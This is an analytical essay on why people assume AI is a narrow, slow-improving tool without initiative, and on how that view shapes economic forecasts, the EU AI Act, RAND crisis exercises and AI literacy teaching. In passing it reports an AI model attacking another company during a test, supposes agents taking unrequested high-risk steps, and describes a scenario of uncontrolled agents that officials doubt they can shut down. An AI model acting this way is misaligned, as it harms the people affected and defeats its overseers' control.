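The psychologist Karl Duncker asked people to fix three candles to a wall and light them, using matches, tacks and some small boxes. The solution is to tack the boxes to the wall and stand the candles in them. Ebel, Völter and colleagues recount in *Functional fixedness in chimpanzees* (2024) that fewer people found it when the materials were inside the boxes than when they lay beside them. A full box looks like a container, so people overlook that it could also be a shelf. Psychologists use the term functional fixedness for cases where an object's familiar use gets in the way of a new one.

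According to Terborg's *Dissipation of Functional Fixedness by Means of Conceptual Grouping Tasks* (1968), Duncker tested few people and reported no significance tests. Another psychologist repeated three of his problems with larger groups and got the same results. Later researchers had students list uses for various objects before they tried such problems. Students who listed the uses they would need almost always succeeded, while at most 58% of the others did. People who solved the candle problem also tended to remember "box" separately, whereas those who failed often remembered "a box of tacks".

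*One Function One Tool?*, a review of research on tool learning, concludes that functional fixedness appears at about the age of six and exists in more than one culture. A little experience may be enough to produce it. Ebel and colleagues let eight chimpanzees drink juice through a hose, while eight others handled the hose without any juice. Each chimpanzee then needed the hose to push food out of a tube. All eight that had only handled the hose succeeded, as did five of the eight drinkers. That difference could easily be chance, but the drinkers were also clearly slower, and six of them sucked on the dry hose. They had drunk through the hose only five times, yet the pattern was the same nine months later.

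Someone who has used a chatbot only for essays might never think of asking it to check a lease. Liu, Karimnazarov and White (2025), in *Trapped by Expectations*, looked for this effect in 450 people. Before a session with ChatGPT, participants rated how well it could do various tasks and reported how often they used chatbots, search engines and voice assistants like Alexa. Frequent search engine users expected ChatGPT to be slightly worse at summarising information, while frequent voice assistant users expected it to be slightly worse at giving step-by-step instructions and weighing up a decision.

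That is what we would expect if people carry over the limits of older tools, but the correlations were only about 0.1, so past habits accounted for roughly 1% of the variation in expectations. The habits were also not randomly assigned. People who searched the web daily wrote the longest prompts, with a median of 60 characters, against 23 for people who seldom or never searched. This fits poorly with the explanation, because people carrying over search-engine habits would presumably have typed a few keywords.

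Functional fixedness could explain why people assume that AI can do only a limited range of tasks, but it has little to do with initiative or pace. Even for range, the effect can't be very strong, since in an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people's expectations of an AI carried over from grammar to travel planning.

### What a thing is for

People also define objects by what their makers intended. In a 2001 experiment, Adi Matan and Susan Carey told children about objects that were made for one purpose, such as making tea, but that someone else now used for another, such as watering flowers. Six-year-olds, like adults, mostly went by the original purpose and called the object a teapot. Four-year-olds showed no clear preference. *Spontaneous categorization of tools based on observation in children and chimpanzees* describes the same shift. At five, children may think an artefact is for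 whatever its user wants, but by seven they think it is for its typical or intended use. *Apes have culture but may not know that they do* treats functional fixedness, in which knowing what a tool is for makes other uses harder to see, as evidence of this shift.

This way of thinking fits language models poorly. Developers train a model to predict text and then to be helpful, without deciding in advance whether it will write wedding speeches or check contracts. But companies sell it as a writing or coding assistant, and a buyer who goes by the label may assume it does nothing else. The same habit could support the assumption about initiative, since a thing that exists to serve its owner's purposes seems to have no purposes of its own. Neither suggestion appears to have been tested on AI.

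### A mistake about the category

Michelene Chi, who studies how people learn science, argues that people sort things into a few basic categories, such as material objects and processes, and that a misconception is hardest to correct when they have put something in the wrong category. Many students, for example, think of electric current as a substance that a battery stores and a lamp uses up. Further facts about current don't help much, because the students take them to be facts about this substance.

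In an experiment published in 2006, James Slotta and Chi taught some students about processes in which a large pattern emerges from many small interactions. These students then studied a text about electricity and understood current better afterwards than students who read the text without that preparation.

If people have categorised AI as a tool, they may interpret evidence against that view in a way that preserves it. This fits how dvd's students reacted when they took an agent's success as a sign that software is easy to build and its failures as product defects. Chi's account explains the assumption about initiative best, but it could also explain the other two, since all three are true of most ordinary tools.

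This explanation is hard to test because almost anything people say about an agent could count as reinterpretation. It also assumes that people have a settled category for AI, but Americans use metaphors of both objects and persons to describe it. The comparison with electric current is also imperfect, because physicists agree on what current is, while AI researchers disagree about whether an agent wants anything.

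Biology may offer a closer parallel. *Students’ “teleological misconceptions” in evolution education* describes a study in which most of the seven- and eight-year-olds preferred to explain the colour of plants by its benefit, that being green helps there to be more plants. For emeralds, they preferred the physical explanation, that emeralds consist of tiny green parts. The paper's subtitle attributes the trouble with such thinking to the "underlying design stance" rather than to the appeal to purposes as such. Students go wrong when they treat a living thing as if somebody had designed it. People do design AI systems, so the mistake there would be to infer that a system can do only what its designers had in mind.

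### Wanting, judging and learning

People think a mind can have more of some capacities than others. In a 2007 study, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner had people compare pairs of characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a sociable robot, and judge which was more capable of, for example, feeling pain or making plans. The answers varied along two main dimensions: experience, which included hunger, fear and pleasure, and agency, which included self-control, memory and planning. People gave the robot almost no experience but a moderate amount of agency.

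People grouped desire with hunger and fear, not with planning. This might explain why dvd's students, who believed that an AI can't want anything, were so sure that it would pursue nothing on its own. But an AI that can plan can take steps nobody specified, even if it wants nothing. The robot's score suggests that people can accept that a machine can plan, at least when they compare it with a baby or a dog, though one robot from 2007 is weak evidence about AI agents.

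Doubts about a machine's inner life may also affect which jobs people give it. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019) found that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. Their research included six experiments with more than 56,000 participants, according to their summary, *Trust in Algorithms* (2019). In one experiment, people clicked on advertisements for financial advice equally often whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm, but they preferred a person for dating advice. The researchers increased trust in an algorithm by making the task seem more objective.

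Someone may think an algorithm competent at dating advice and still prefer to hear it from a person, so this preference does not necessarily show that people assume algorithms have a narrow range. The preference may also depend on the subject. In Antoniou's (2025) *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, participants evaluated answers to objective and subjective questions in economics and did not systematically favour the human ones. However, people had by then had three years to get used to chatbots, and even subjective questions about economics are very different from questions about dating.

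Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) report the most relevant finding on pace. In seven preregistered studies, consumers tended to avoid algorithmic advice because they assumed that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from their mistakes. They were less reluctant when the researchers emphasised that the algorithm could learn. A chatbot that repeats an error in every new conversation will seem to confirm the assumption. Still, someone could easily believe that a company will release a better system next year without believing that a system can learn from its own errors, or vice versa.

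### Growth that people underestimate

Even people who know that AI is improving may expect too little of it if the improvement compounds. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* uses the example of an index that stands at 3 in 1971 and rises to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over the next four years, multiplying by about 2.7 each year. The table compares the correct continuation with two intuitive ones.

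| Year | Correct | Adding the latest increase (93) each year | Multiplying by 1.22 each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 148 | 148 | 148 |
| 1976 | 403 | 241 | 181 |
| 1978 | 2,981 | 427 | 270 |
| 1980 | 22,026 | 613 | 402 |

Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend series like this in 1975, and their answers resembled the last column. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* summarises the result as a formula. If the true series grows as *e*^(*bx*), where *x* counts the years, people continue it roughly as *e*^(*βbx*), with *β* usually below 0.2. In the example *b* is 1, so a *β* of 0.2 gives a yearly factor of *e*^0.2, or 1.22. Showing people more data points didn't help. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977) reports that people were much more accurate when the series was reversed, so that it fell from 22,026 towards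 3, though even then only about a quarter of them performed to the statistical norm.

The error also appears outside the laboratory. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, define it as the tendency to intuitively judge exponential functions as if they were straight lines. They found that more biased households borrowed more and saved less, even after allowing for many other differences.

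People can also misjudge growth that has already happened. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* describes a study in which participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days in March 2020. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. Some of the error depends on how the growth is described. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, 90% of participants showed the bias when they read that infections grew by 26% a day, but only 67% did when they read that infections doubled every three days. The median guess was 15,000 cases in the first group and 256,000 in the second, while the correct answer was about a million.

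*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* suggests that people may be making the same mistake about AI. It estimates that AI capabilities double every seven months, or more than triple each year, which would make AI about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030. It adds that real-world tasks may not follow this trend. People who underestimate growth should give late dates, so the public's cautious forecast of 2037 for eight-hour software tasks is consistent with the bias. The predictions of dvd's students fit less well, because they were moderately aggressive for particular abilities.

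It is also a bias only if the growth really is exponential. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to data from the evaluator METR and found that its steepest point had already passed. They said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. A slowdown looks less plausible at the end of 2026, because agents now finish day-long software jobs, but in February someone who expected one could have cited the fitted curve as evidence.

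### The fixed-task problem

Participants in the growth experiments usually saw the numbers, whereas most people judge AI by the tasks they happen to give it. A student who sets a chatbot the same easy homework every year will see no improvement once it can do that homework. Test designers call this a ceiling effect, and one of their standard formulas shows how it works. If a system has ability *a* and a task has difficulty *d*, its chance of success is

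*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*a* − *d*))).

Suppose a chatbot's ability is three units above the difficulty of a student's homework, and it gets 95% of the answers right. A new version gains another three units and gets 99.8% right, so the student sees about one fewer wrong answer in every twenty. The same improvement raises the success rate on a research task five units harder than the homework from 12% to 73%, so a researcher sees a system that usually failed become one that usually works.

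Students' work also gets harder as they get older. If *d* rises as fast as *a*, the difference between them stays the same, and a student would keep seeing the same share of errors throughout her education. One reader of dvd's account compared this with smartphones. Most people would probably say that phones haven't improved in ten years, but they would complain if they had to use a ten-year-old one. Giving students the GPT-4 of 2023 for this year's coursework would be a similar test. GPT-2, which they did try, was too old to show them how much had changed since 2023.

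The way students use a chatbot can also hide progress. dvd reports that many students had never heard the advice to give it the syllabus, slides and readings before using it to study, so they got poor results and blamed the model. Newer versions will also lack what the lecturer said in week three unless someone provides it.

The fixed-task problem explains only the assumption about pace. AI has stopped improving at the student's homework, so she makes no error until she draws a wider conclusion from that.

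### Explanations that need no bias

Limited experience could account for all three assumptions, since using a free chatbot for a few purposes seems to confirm each of them. Even people with technical training may lack wider experience. One of dvd's readers described a younger brother in Britain who had just graduated in software engineering, used only ChatGPT's free plan and had never heard of Claude Code. He doubted that AI would come up in a job interview, but the interview was entirely about it. This is one anecdote, but it shows that a trained programmer can be unaware of AI agents, and a history student could easily be too.

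The design of chatbots makes such gaps likely. Duncker's participants could see the box, whereas Furze (2026) points out in *IYKYK* that a chatbot's blank text field and blinking cursor give no sign of what the system can do. He cites usability tests from 2025 in which most participants didn't expect AI features to exist, didn't notice them and couldn't find them even when told to look.

Teachers' warnings are another possible cause. dvd says it was "very clear" that professors' warnings that AI is unreliable contributed to the students' scepticism about progress. Such warnings can slow learning even in someone who reasons perfectly. The standard model of learning that Biswas and colleagues used treats a person's starting belief as a number of imagined earlier answers. If the warnings are equivalent to ten such answers, five of them wrong, then after ten correct answers in a row a student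 should put the chatbot's reliability at 15 out of 20, or 75%. After 30 correct answers, she should put it at 35 out of 40, which is still under 90%.

The participants in that experiment changed their minds more slowly than they should have according to the model, even accounting for how firmly they held their starting beliefs. So reasonable caution probably doesn't fully explain why they were slow. Warnings about reliability are also a weak reason to believe that progress is slow, because an unreliable system can be improving quickly.

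People also have good reason to discount what companies say. If a company would call its new model a breakthrough whether or not it was one, the announcement carries no information, and someone who has heard it every year is right to ignore it. The students' comparison with iPhones suggests that they had learned this rule from other products. But people who follow the rule will also ignore the announcement in a year when it is true, unless they hear the news from a source with nothing to sell. It is unknown how many people reason like this, since dvd's classes are the main evidence on both warnings and hype.

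### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they differ in what they predict.

| Explanation | Assumption it could explain | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Functional fixedness | Range | People who have used an AI for one job think of fewer other jobs for it than people who have never used it |
| Intended function | Range, perhaps initiative | The same system seems narrower if its makers say they built it for one purpose |
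| Wrong category | Mainly initiative | A demonstration changes little unless a lesson about agents comes first |
| Denial of feelings | Initiative | People who hear that an AI has no feelings expect it to plan less |
| Subjective tasks | Range | People expect less of an AI when the same task sounds like a matter of taste |
| Belief that algorithms can't learn | Pace | People forecast faster progress after seeing an AI correct its own mistakes |
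| Underestimated growth | Pace | People with accurate past figures still forecast too little |
| Fixed tasks | Pace | People notice a better model on hard tasks but not on easy ones |
| Limited experience | All three | Using a capable agent on varied work changes people's minds |
| Teachers' warnings | Pace | Students who hear fewer warnings see more progress |
| Discounting of company claims | Pace | Independent test results persuade people, but company announcements don't |

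Functional fixedness and limited experience make opposite predictions about someone who has used AI for a single job. Researchers could assign people who have never used a chatbot to three groups. One would use an assistant only to correct grammar, another for several unrelated jobs, and the third not at all. Everyone would then list what else it might do. If the grammar group listed less than the group that hadn't used the assistant, that would be Duncker's functional fixedness. If it listed more, limited experience would be the better explanation. Liu and colleagues' data slightly favour limited experience, because heavier users of ChatGPT expected it to handle a wider variety of requests, but they had chosen how much to use it.

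A second experiment could test the different explanations for why progress seems slow. Participants would compare a 2023 model with a current one, without knowing which was which, on either easy homework or a difficult project with a clear result. If people miss the improvement because their tasks stay the same, those given the project should notice it. Researchers would then show everyone the same record of test scores, attributed to either the developer or an independent laboratory, and ask for a forecast. If the source made no difference and people still forecast too little progress, the most likely cause would be that they underestimate exponential growth, and expressing the record as a doubling time should reduce the error. Scoring the forecasts would take a few years, unless the researchers ended the record in 2024 and recruited people who didn't know the later scores.

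Initiative needs a different test, because dvd's students had already used an agent and kept their view. Participants could watch an agent take a step that nobody had requested, then predict whether it would do so again on an unrelated task. Half of them would first learn how a system can pursue a goal without feelings or wants. If only that half expected the agent to do so again, this would be the first real evidence that Chi's account applies to AI. If both halves expected it, the students may have kept their view because Claude Code never surprised them enough.

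## What the assumption does to economic forecasts, law and crisis planning

dvd's students staked only their own careers on slow progress. Economists, lawmakers and security officials make plans for everyone else, and some of those plans look as if their authors had a specialised tool in mind. A growth forecast may count only the tasks that today's AI can help with, or a law may ask what a system is for when it has no particular purpose. But a plan can look like this for other reasons. The economist may have had no data on anything except today's AI, and the lawmakers may have followed an older law or given way in a negotiation.

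### Three fractions and a small number

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2024. He circulated it that year and published the final version as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). It concerns total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. By a result called Hulten's theorem, small savings add up in a simple way:

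productivity gain = share of the economy's work that AI affects × average cost saving on that work.

Acemoglu built the share from two earlier estimates, as the critical essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* explains. AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and companies could profitably automate 23% of those, which leaves 4.6%. For the saving, he used experiments in which AI assistants cut labour costs by about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the work, so the overall saving is about 14.4%. The gain over ten years is then

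0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%.

Most experiments on AI and productivity involve easy tasks with a clear measure of success. Acemoglu allowed for smaller cost savings on harder tasks and estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by roughly 0.55% over ten years.

Each of the three fractions reflects part of the tool model. The 20% limits the range of AI to tasks that researchers in 2023 thought language models could speed up, and leaves the other four-fifths of the economy unchanged by AI for a decade. The 23%, which concerns pace, comes from research on computer vision, where automation was usually too expensive to be worthwhile. Acemoglu applied it to ten years of AI in general. The 27% relates more to initiative, because the experiments kept a person in the job and gave them an assistant.

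If any one of these fractions is three times too low, the gain rises to 2%. If all three are, the errors multiply and the gain is about 18% over the decade, or 1.7% a year. This shows how much the small estimate depends on all three assumptions being right. It is not a forecast, and the formula is least reliable for changes that large.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* instead objects that the paper claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the most important channels. Scientific discovery is an obvious candidate, since a new drug or material can be worth far more than the research time AI saved.

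Acemoglu doesn't seem to have mistaken AGI for a tool, however. In June 2026 he told Lichtenberg (*Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, 2026) that very large productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", and that he doubted we were near it. That is a forecast about when AGI will arrive, and it is compatible with an accurate idea of what AGI would be.

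He also stood by his estimate that companies would profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term, even though AI had improved a great deal in the two years since he made it. He may have underestimated the pace of improvement, or he may have thought the obstacles lay mostly in companies. His remarks to Lichtenberg support both readings, since he said that current models can't read a room or connect distant ideas, and that the cost of fitting them into a business can cancel out the savings. In 2024, he also had few experiments to choose from, and all of them tested assistants because those were the systems available.

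### When nothing is left for people to do

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) defined AGI as AI that can perform every task humans can, and asked what would happen to output and wages on the way there. They divided work into very small tasks and ranked these by complexity, for example by how much computing a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain threshold, only people can do the rest, and the threshold keeps rising. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it.

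| Scenario | Automation | Output and wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Both grow at about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Every task within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse; output eventually grows 18% a year |
| AGI in 5 years | Every task within five years | Wages collapse after about three years; growth takes off sooner |
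| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, then a long tail of hard ones | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

The 18% looks alarming next to Acemoglu's 0.66%, but it follows from a short formula. Once machines can do everything, long-run growth in the model is

*g* = (*A* − *ρ* − *δ*) / *η*.

Here *A* is what a unit of capital produces in a year (0.5), *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future (0.04), *δ* is how fast capital wears out (0.1), and *η* is how much people dislike uneven consumption (2). Growth is then 0.36 / 2, or 18%. If a unit of capital produced half as much, growth would be only 5.5%. So the 18% figure depends on how productive an economy made entirely of machines would be, which nobody has observed.

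The collapse in wages is a more robust result. Korinek and Suh prove that it happens under full automation however much people save, because a worker is then worth only as much as the machine that could do the same job. In one exception they consider, wages could keep growing even after machines could do all work, if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges.

This forecast drops the assumption of limited range, and its five-year case also drops the assumption of slow pace. But its AGI still has no initiative, and enters the equations as capital that earns a return for its owner, as factories and power plants do. This simplification is reasonable for a growth model, but it means that even the economists furthest from the tool model have described an AGI that does whatever its owner assigns it.

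### Fast progress and ordinary growth

Most forecasters expect a future much closer to Acemoglu's than to one with AGI in five years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an analyst's 2025 estimate, made using the Penn Wharton Budget Model, that AI would make GDP 1.5% larger by 2035. The OECD expected AI to add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in the most exposed countries.

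Karger and colleagues then asked forecasters directly about pace. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. All read three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, runs businesses as well as a very good chief executive, and operates robots that can work in any home or factory. The researchers stressed that the descriptions covered what AI could do, and that adoption might lag behind.

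Economists gave the rapid description a 14% chance on average, and the "moderate" one, in which AI can finish five-day coding jobs, 47%, so they had not assumed that AI would stand still. If anything, the remaining 39%, for the "slow" description, was too high. In that description, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and by late 2026 agents were often finishing jobs of that length.

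Even so, the median economist forecast growth of 2.5% a year, compared with official forecasts of about 2%. When asked to suppose that AI had progressed rapidly, the median economist raised the forecast for 2050 to only 3.5%, while AI experts went to 5.3%, as Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports. The economists' extra percentage point would make the economy of 2050 a quarter larger. But if their forecasts were low because they expected slow progress, supposing rapid progress should have raised them much more. Karger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by breaking down the disagreement among experts, who differed mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy.

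Explaining their forecasts, the economists wrote that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. They also noted that power plants and data centres take years to build, chips are scarce, populations are ageing, trade wars may get worse, and no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. Some expected human labour to remain a bottleneck in parts of the economy that AI can't easily reach. Much of this overlaps with the argument of "AI as Normal Technology".

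Korinek and Suh's own figures show how much a bottleneck can limit output. Their model begins with machines able to do 61% of tasks. The tasks depend on each other, as a restaurant needs both an oven and a cook, so even an unlimited supply of machines would raise output by only about half. If people kept a tenth of the tasks, output could reach about 23 times its starting level. If no tasks were left for people, output would have no limit. The economists' defence is therefore strong as long as AI can't do a fair amount of the work, which again assumes that its range is limited.

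A bottleneck that limits growth won't necessarily protect workers either. Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that accounts for a tenth of the economy in their model. Even under business as usual, wages then peak after about ten years, and eventually a worker earns no more than a machine.

The economists may have accepted the description of rapid progress and still reasoned about a better tool, much as dvd's students did with the definition of general AI. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary complained that they treat AI as a "productivity multiplier for existing workflows", and the survey results don't rule this out. But the economists were far from certain, and their 80% range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress ran from 1% to 7%.

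Range matters more for the policies the economists chose. About 72% supported retraining for workers whose jobs are at risk, while 37% supported a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee. Retraining makes sense if displaced workers have other jobs to move into. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios they can still find work, but they earn only what it would cost to have a machine do it. The economists may have had ordinary reasons for their choice, though. They expected a basic income to lead many people to stop working, and thought retraining would bring almost three million Americans into the labour force even if progress was rapid.

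### A law that asks what a system is for

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems mainly by what people would use them for. The proposal banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. It set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, which included ranking job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. It left most other systems alone, apart from some transparency rules. A system's category depended on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents.

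The proposal is harder to apply to a language model than to an X-ray reader, because the developer may release the model without specifying a use. If a recruitment agency then uses it to rank applicants, the proposal makes the agency responsible for a high-risk system. The agency would have to document training data it has never seen and correct faults in a model it can't change, while the developer, which could do both, might have no obligations.

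Governments noticed the gap a year before ChatGPT came out. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the negotiations between member states, suggested a clause that would largely have exempted developers of general-purpose systems. By December 2022 the member states instead wanted some of the high-risk duties to apply to any general-purpose system that people might put to a high-risk use. The European Parliament preferred separate duties for what it called foundation models. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, partly out of concern for European developers. The negotiators reached an agreement that December.

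The law they adopted in 2024 keeps the high-risk uses and adds a chapter on general-purpose models. Developers of these models must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations poses systemic risk.

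A smaller change in the wording of the EU's AI Act concerns who sets a system's goals. The 2021 proposal defined AI as software that produces outputs for "human-defined objectives". In the final law the objectives are "explicit or implicit", and a person need not have defined them. The preamble also mentions models that copy themselves and problems of control. Lawmakers had stopped assuming that a person sets every goal, though they were also aligning the text with a definition that the OECD had just revised.

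The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers can show that they meet the duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. The high-risk rules, the core of the original proposal, were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying most of them by up to 16 months.

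Regulating by use still has several advantages. An error that is harmless in a limerick can be dangerous in a hospital discharge letter, so it makes sense to check the letter more carefully. A rule about ranking job applicants protects them whether the recruiter uses a specialised program or a general model, and it doesn't need rewriting each time the models improve. Regulating by use also gives the work to inspectors who know the field, such as medical regulators, who can judge whether a dose is safe without having a view on AGI.

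Regulating AI by its use works less well when the harm comes before anybody has chosen a use, as when an OpenAI model attacked another company during a test. It also works less well for an agent that picks its own steps. If a manager asks one to cut staffing costs, the agent might start ranking employees for dismissal, a high-risk use that neither the developer nor the manager intended.

EU product-safety law is enough on its own to explain why the Commission began with intended purpose. That law had long required makers of toys, lifts and medical devices to show that each product was safe for its purpose, and the Commission built the Act on the same foundations. Most AI on sale in early 2021 was also specialised, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 the year before. The tool model might help explain why nobody gave general systems their own category at the start, but we can't tell from the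 drafts alone what their writers imagined. The later changes look much more like bargaining. Member states went from exempting developers to imposing obligations on them within about a year, and their mental models are unlikely to have changed so fast.

### Rehearsing the day after AGI

RAND, an American research organisation, has been running two-hour exercises in which players face a sudden AI crisis. Usually, 10 to 16 players take the parts of senior members of the US National Security Council. They hear about the crisis, discuss what to advise the president, and then learn that the situation has changed, generally for the worse. By autumn 2025, Rich Girven of RAND had counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

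RAND has published accounts of three of the American scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a race with China. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a cyberattack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a pandemic. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that adapted the method for officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, who played cabinet ministers.

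| Scenario | Runs and players | The AI's part in the story | What players wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 runs | A prize. China plans to reach AGI within a year, then an American company says it has done so | Ways to check such claims, and often more money, energy and data for American companies |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 runs, 50 players | An attacker. Uncontrolled AI agents spread through the world's infrastructure | Fast attribution, targeted shutdowns, backup systems and a private channel to China |
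| Viral Uplift | 10 runs, 119 players | A means. People use AI to create biological weapons | Above all, better biological surveillance and early warning |
| European exercises | 3 runs, 15–20 players each | A product. Criminals misuse a model that the government has backed | Agreed thresholds for a crisis, independent testing and reviews of cyber defences |

Players mostly treated the AI as the script presented it. In Two Moonshots, they argued about what the United States would lose if China built AGI first. Those who thought the first country to do so would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, even if that meant bypassing normal procedures. Others worried more about the danger to humanity and would have given up some advantage for an understanding with China. They may have been thinking of AGI as an actor with its own aims, but people also negotiate over nuclear weapons,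 which have no aims.

In Robot Insurgency the players did treat the AI as an actor. They asked about its motives and psychology, how to communicate with it, and what rules of engagement should apply. But by then RAND had told them the agents were acting autonomously.

The opening of that scenario is more revealing, because nobody yet knew who was behind an attack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Players considered China, terrorists and a rogue AI, and found that the best response to one suspect could rule out the best response to another. Mobilising against China, for instance, would wreck the cooperation they needed to contain a rogue AI. So at least some players could imagine an AI attacking on its own initiative before anyone confirmed it. But taking part in a series about AGI was itself a strong hint, and Smith and colleagues don't count how many players suspected each culprit.

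The reports therefore don't show whether officials left to themselves would treat AGI as an asset, an actor or both. The players also weren't typical officials. Of the 50 in Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, chosen for their knowledge of AI. The exercises also show little about pace, because RAND set them only 12 to 18 months ahead and told players to assume the world had otherwise barely changed. A longer game such as Intelligence Rising is better suited to studying pace.

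The four runs of Robot Insurgency give some reason to question the belief of dvd's students that someone can always switch off a misbehaving AI. In every run, players wanted to shut down the infected systems but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, and they would have needed help from the manufacturers, some of which were abroad. A few players suggested building physical switches into the machines.

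Evidence about real planning has to come from outside the exercises. In September 2025 about 80 people from government, industry and research met at the US Capitol, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises what they said. Participants described the leading systems as largely tools that help people work and still depend on human direction. Several speakers complained that the government's efforts were fragmented and mostly aimed at current applications, with little preparation for systems that do research or act alone for long periods.

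One would expect this from officials who hold the tool model, but also from agencies that lack technical staff and have to deal with the products in front of them. The speakers themselves blamed a lack of institutional capacity. They were also likely to find the government unprepared, because they had come to an event about the risks of AGI organised with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the subject.

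Politics can make officials reluctant to act even when they see the problem clearly. In the European exercises, the government had publicly funded the company whose model criminals were using. The players understood that acting against the company would mean admitting a failure and damaging a national asset, and they had no independent way to check its claims about the risks. A more accurate idea of AI would not have removed either difficulty.

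Some of the measures players wanted would help whatever the AI turned out to be. In Robot Insurgency, players called these "no-regret" options. They included stronger defences for power and water systems, isolation of data centres that might be infected, and plans for disabling dangerous robots and vehicles. A government could justify most of these measures to an official who thinks AI is only a tool but fears Chinese hackers.

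## How teaching can reinforce or correct the tool model

Most of the officials who now plan for AI left school before the subject was taught. Their successors are learning about it in class as part of AI literacy, the knowledge and skills people need to understand, use and judge AI. jeremierostan's *Your AILit Framework is Here!* cites surveys finding that 88% of European 13- to 15-year-olds and 96% of 16- to 18-year-olds use AI several times a week or more. Most of their experience probably comes from chatbots, so a course that only explains how to use a chatbot well could easily strengthen the tool model.

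### What the curricula cover

*What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020) reviews 150 documents, including university syllabuses, opinion polls and research on how children see robots, and lists 17 competencies for people with no technical training. Its definition of AI literacy includes being able to "use AI as a tool online, at home, and in the workplace", although "tool" may just mean something useful. The table shows the competencies that come closest to the three assumptions, and how a pupil could master them without giving up the tool model.

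| | What learners should be able to do | How the tool model could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Tell general from narrow AI; know which problems AI handles well and badly | Pupils memorise two definitions and a list of weaknesses that soon goes out of date |
| Initiative | Know that some AI systems physically act on the world, and that people program them | Pupils think only robots act, and that a programmer chose every step |
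| Pace | Imagine future uses of AI and their effects | Pupils invent a product without considering how soon it could exist |
| AGI | Know that general AI differs from narrow AI; discuss the "singularity", when machines surpass human intelligence | Pupils file the subject under science fiction |

The competency on general and narrow AI addresses the tool model most directly, but teaching it can achieve little. For example, dvd's students accepted the distinction and still thought AI had progressed slowly.

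Long and Magerko wrote in 2020 that people were still better than AI at most tasks involving creativity, emotion, social interaction or applying knowledge from one field to another. That was reasonable two years before ChatGPT, but a teacher who uses the list today is teaching pupils the limits of older systems.

The paper's best example of initiative appears under ethics. A passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport "as fast as possible", and it drives at 125 miles per hour. Pupils can see that the car did something the passenger never wanted without believing that it has feelings or a plan of its own. The competency on acting in the world, by contrast, concerns robots that walk along a path or jump back from an obstacle. A pupil could learn it thoroughly without realising that a program might send an email nobody asked for.

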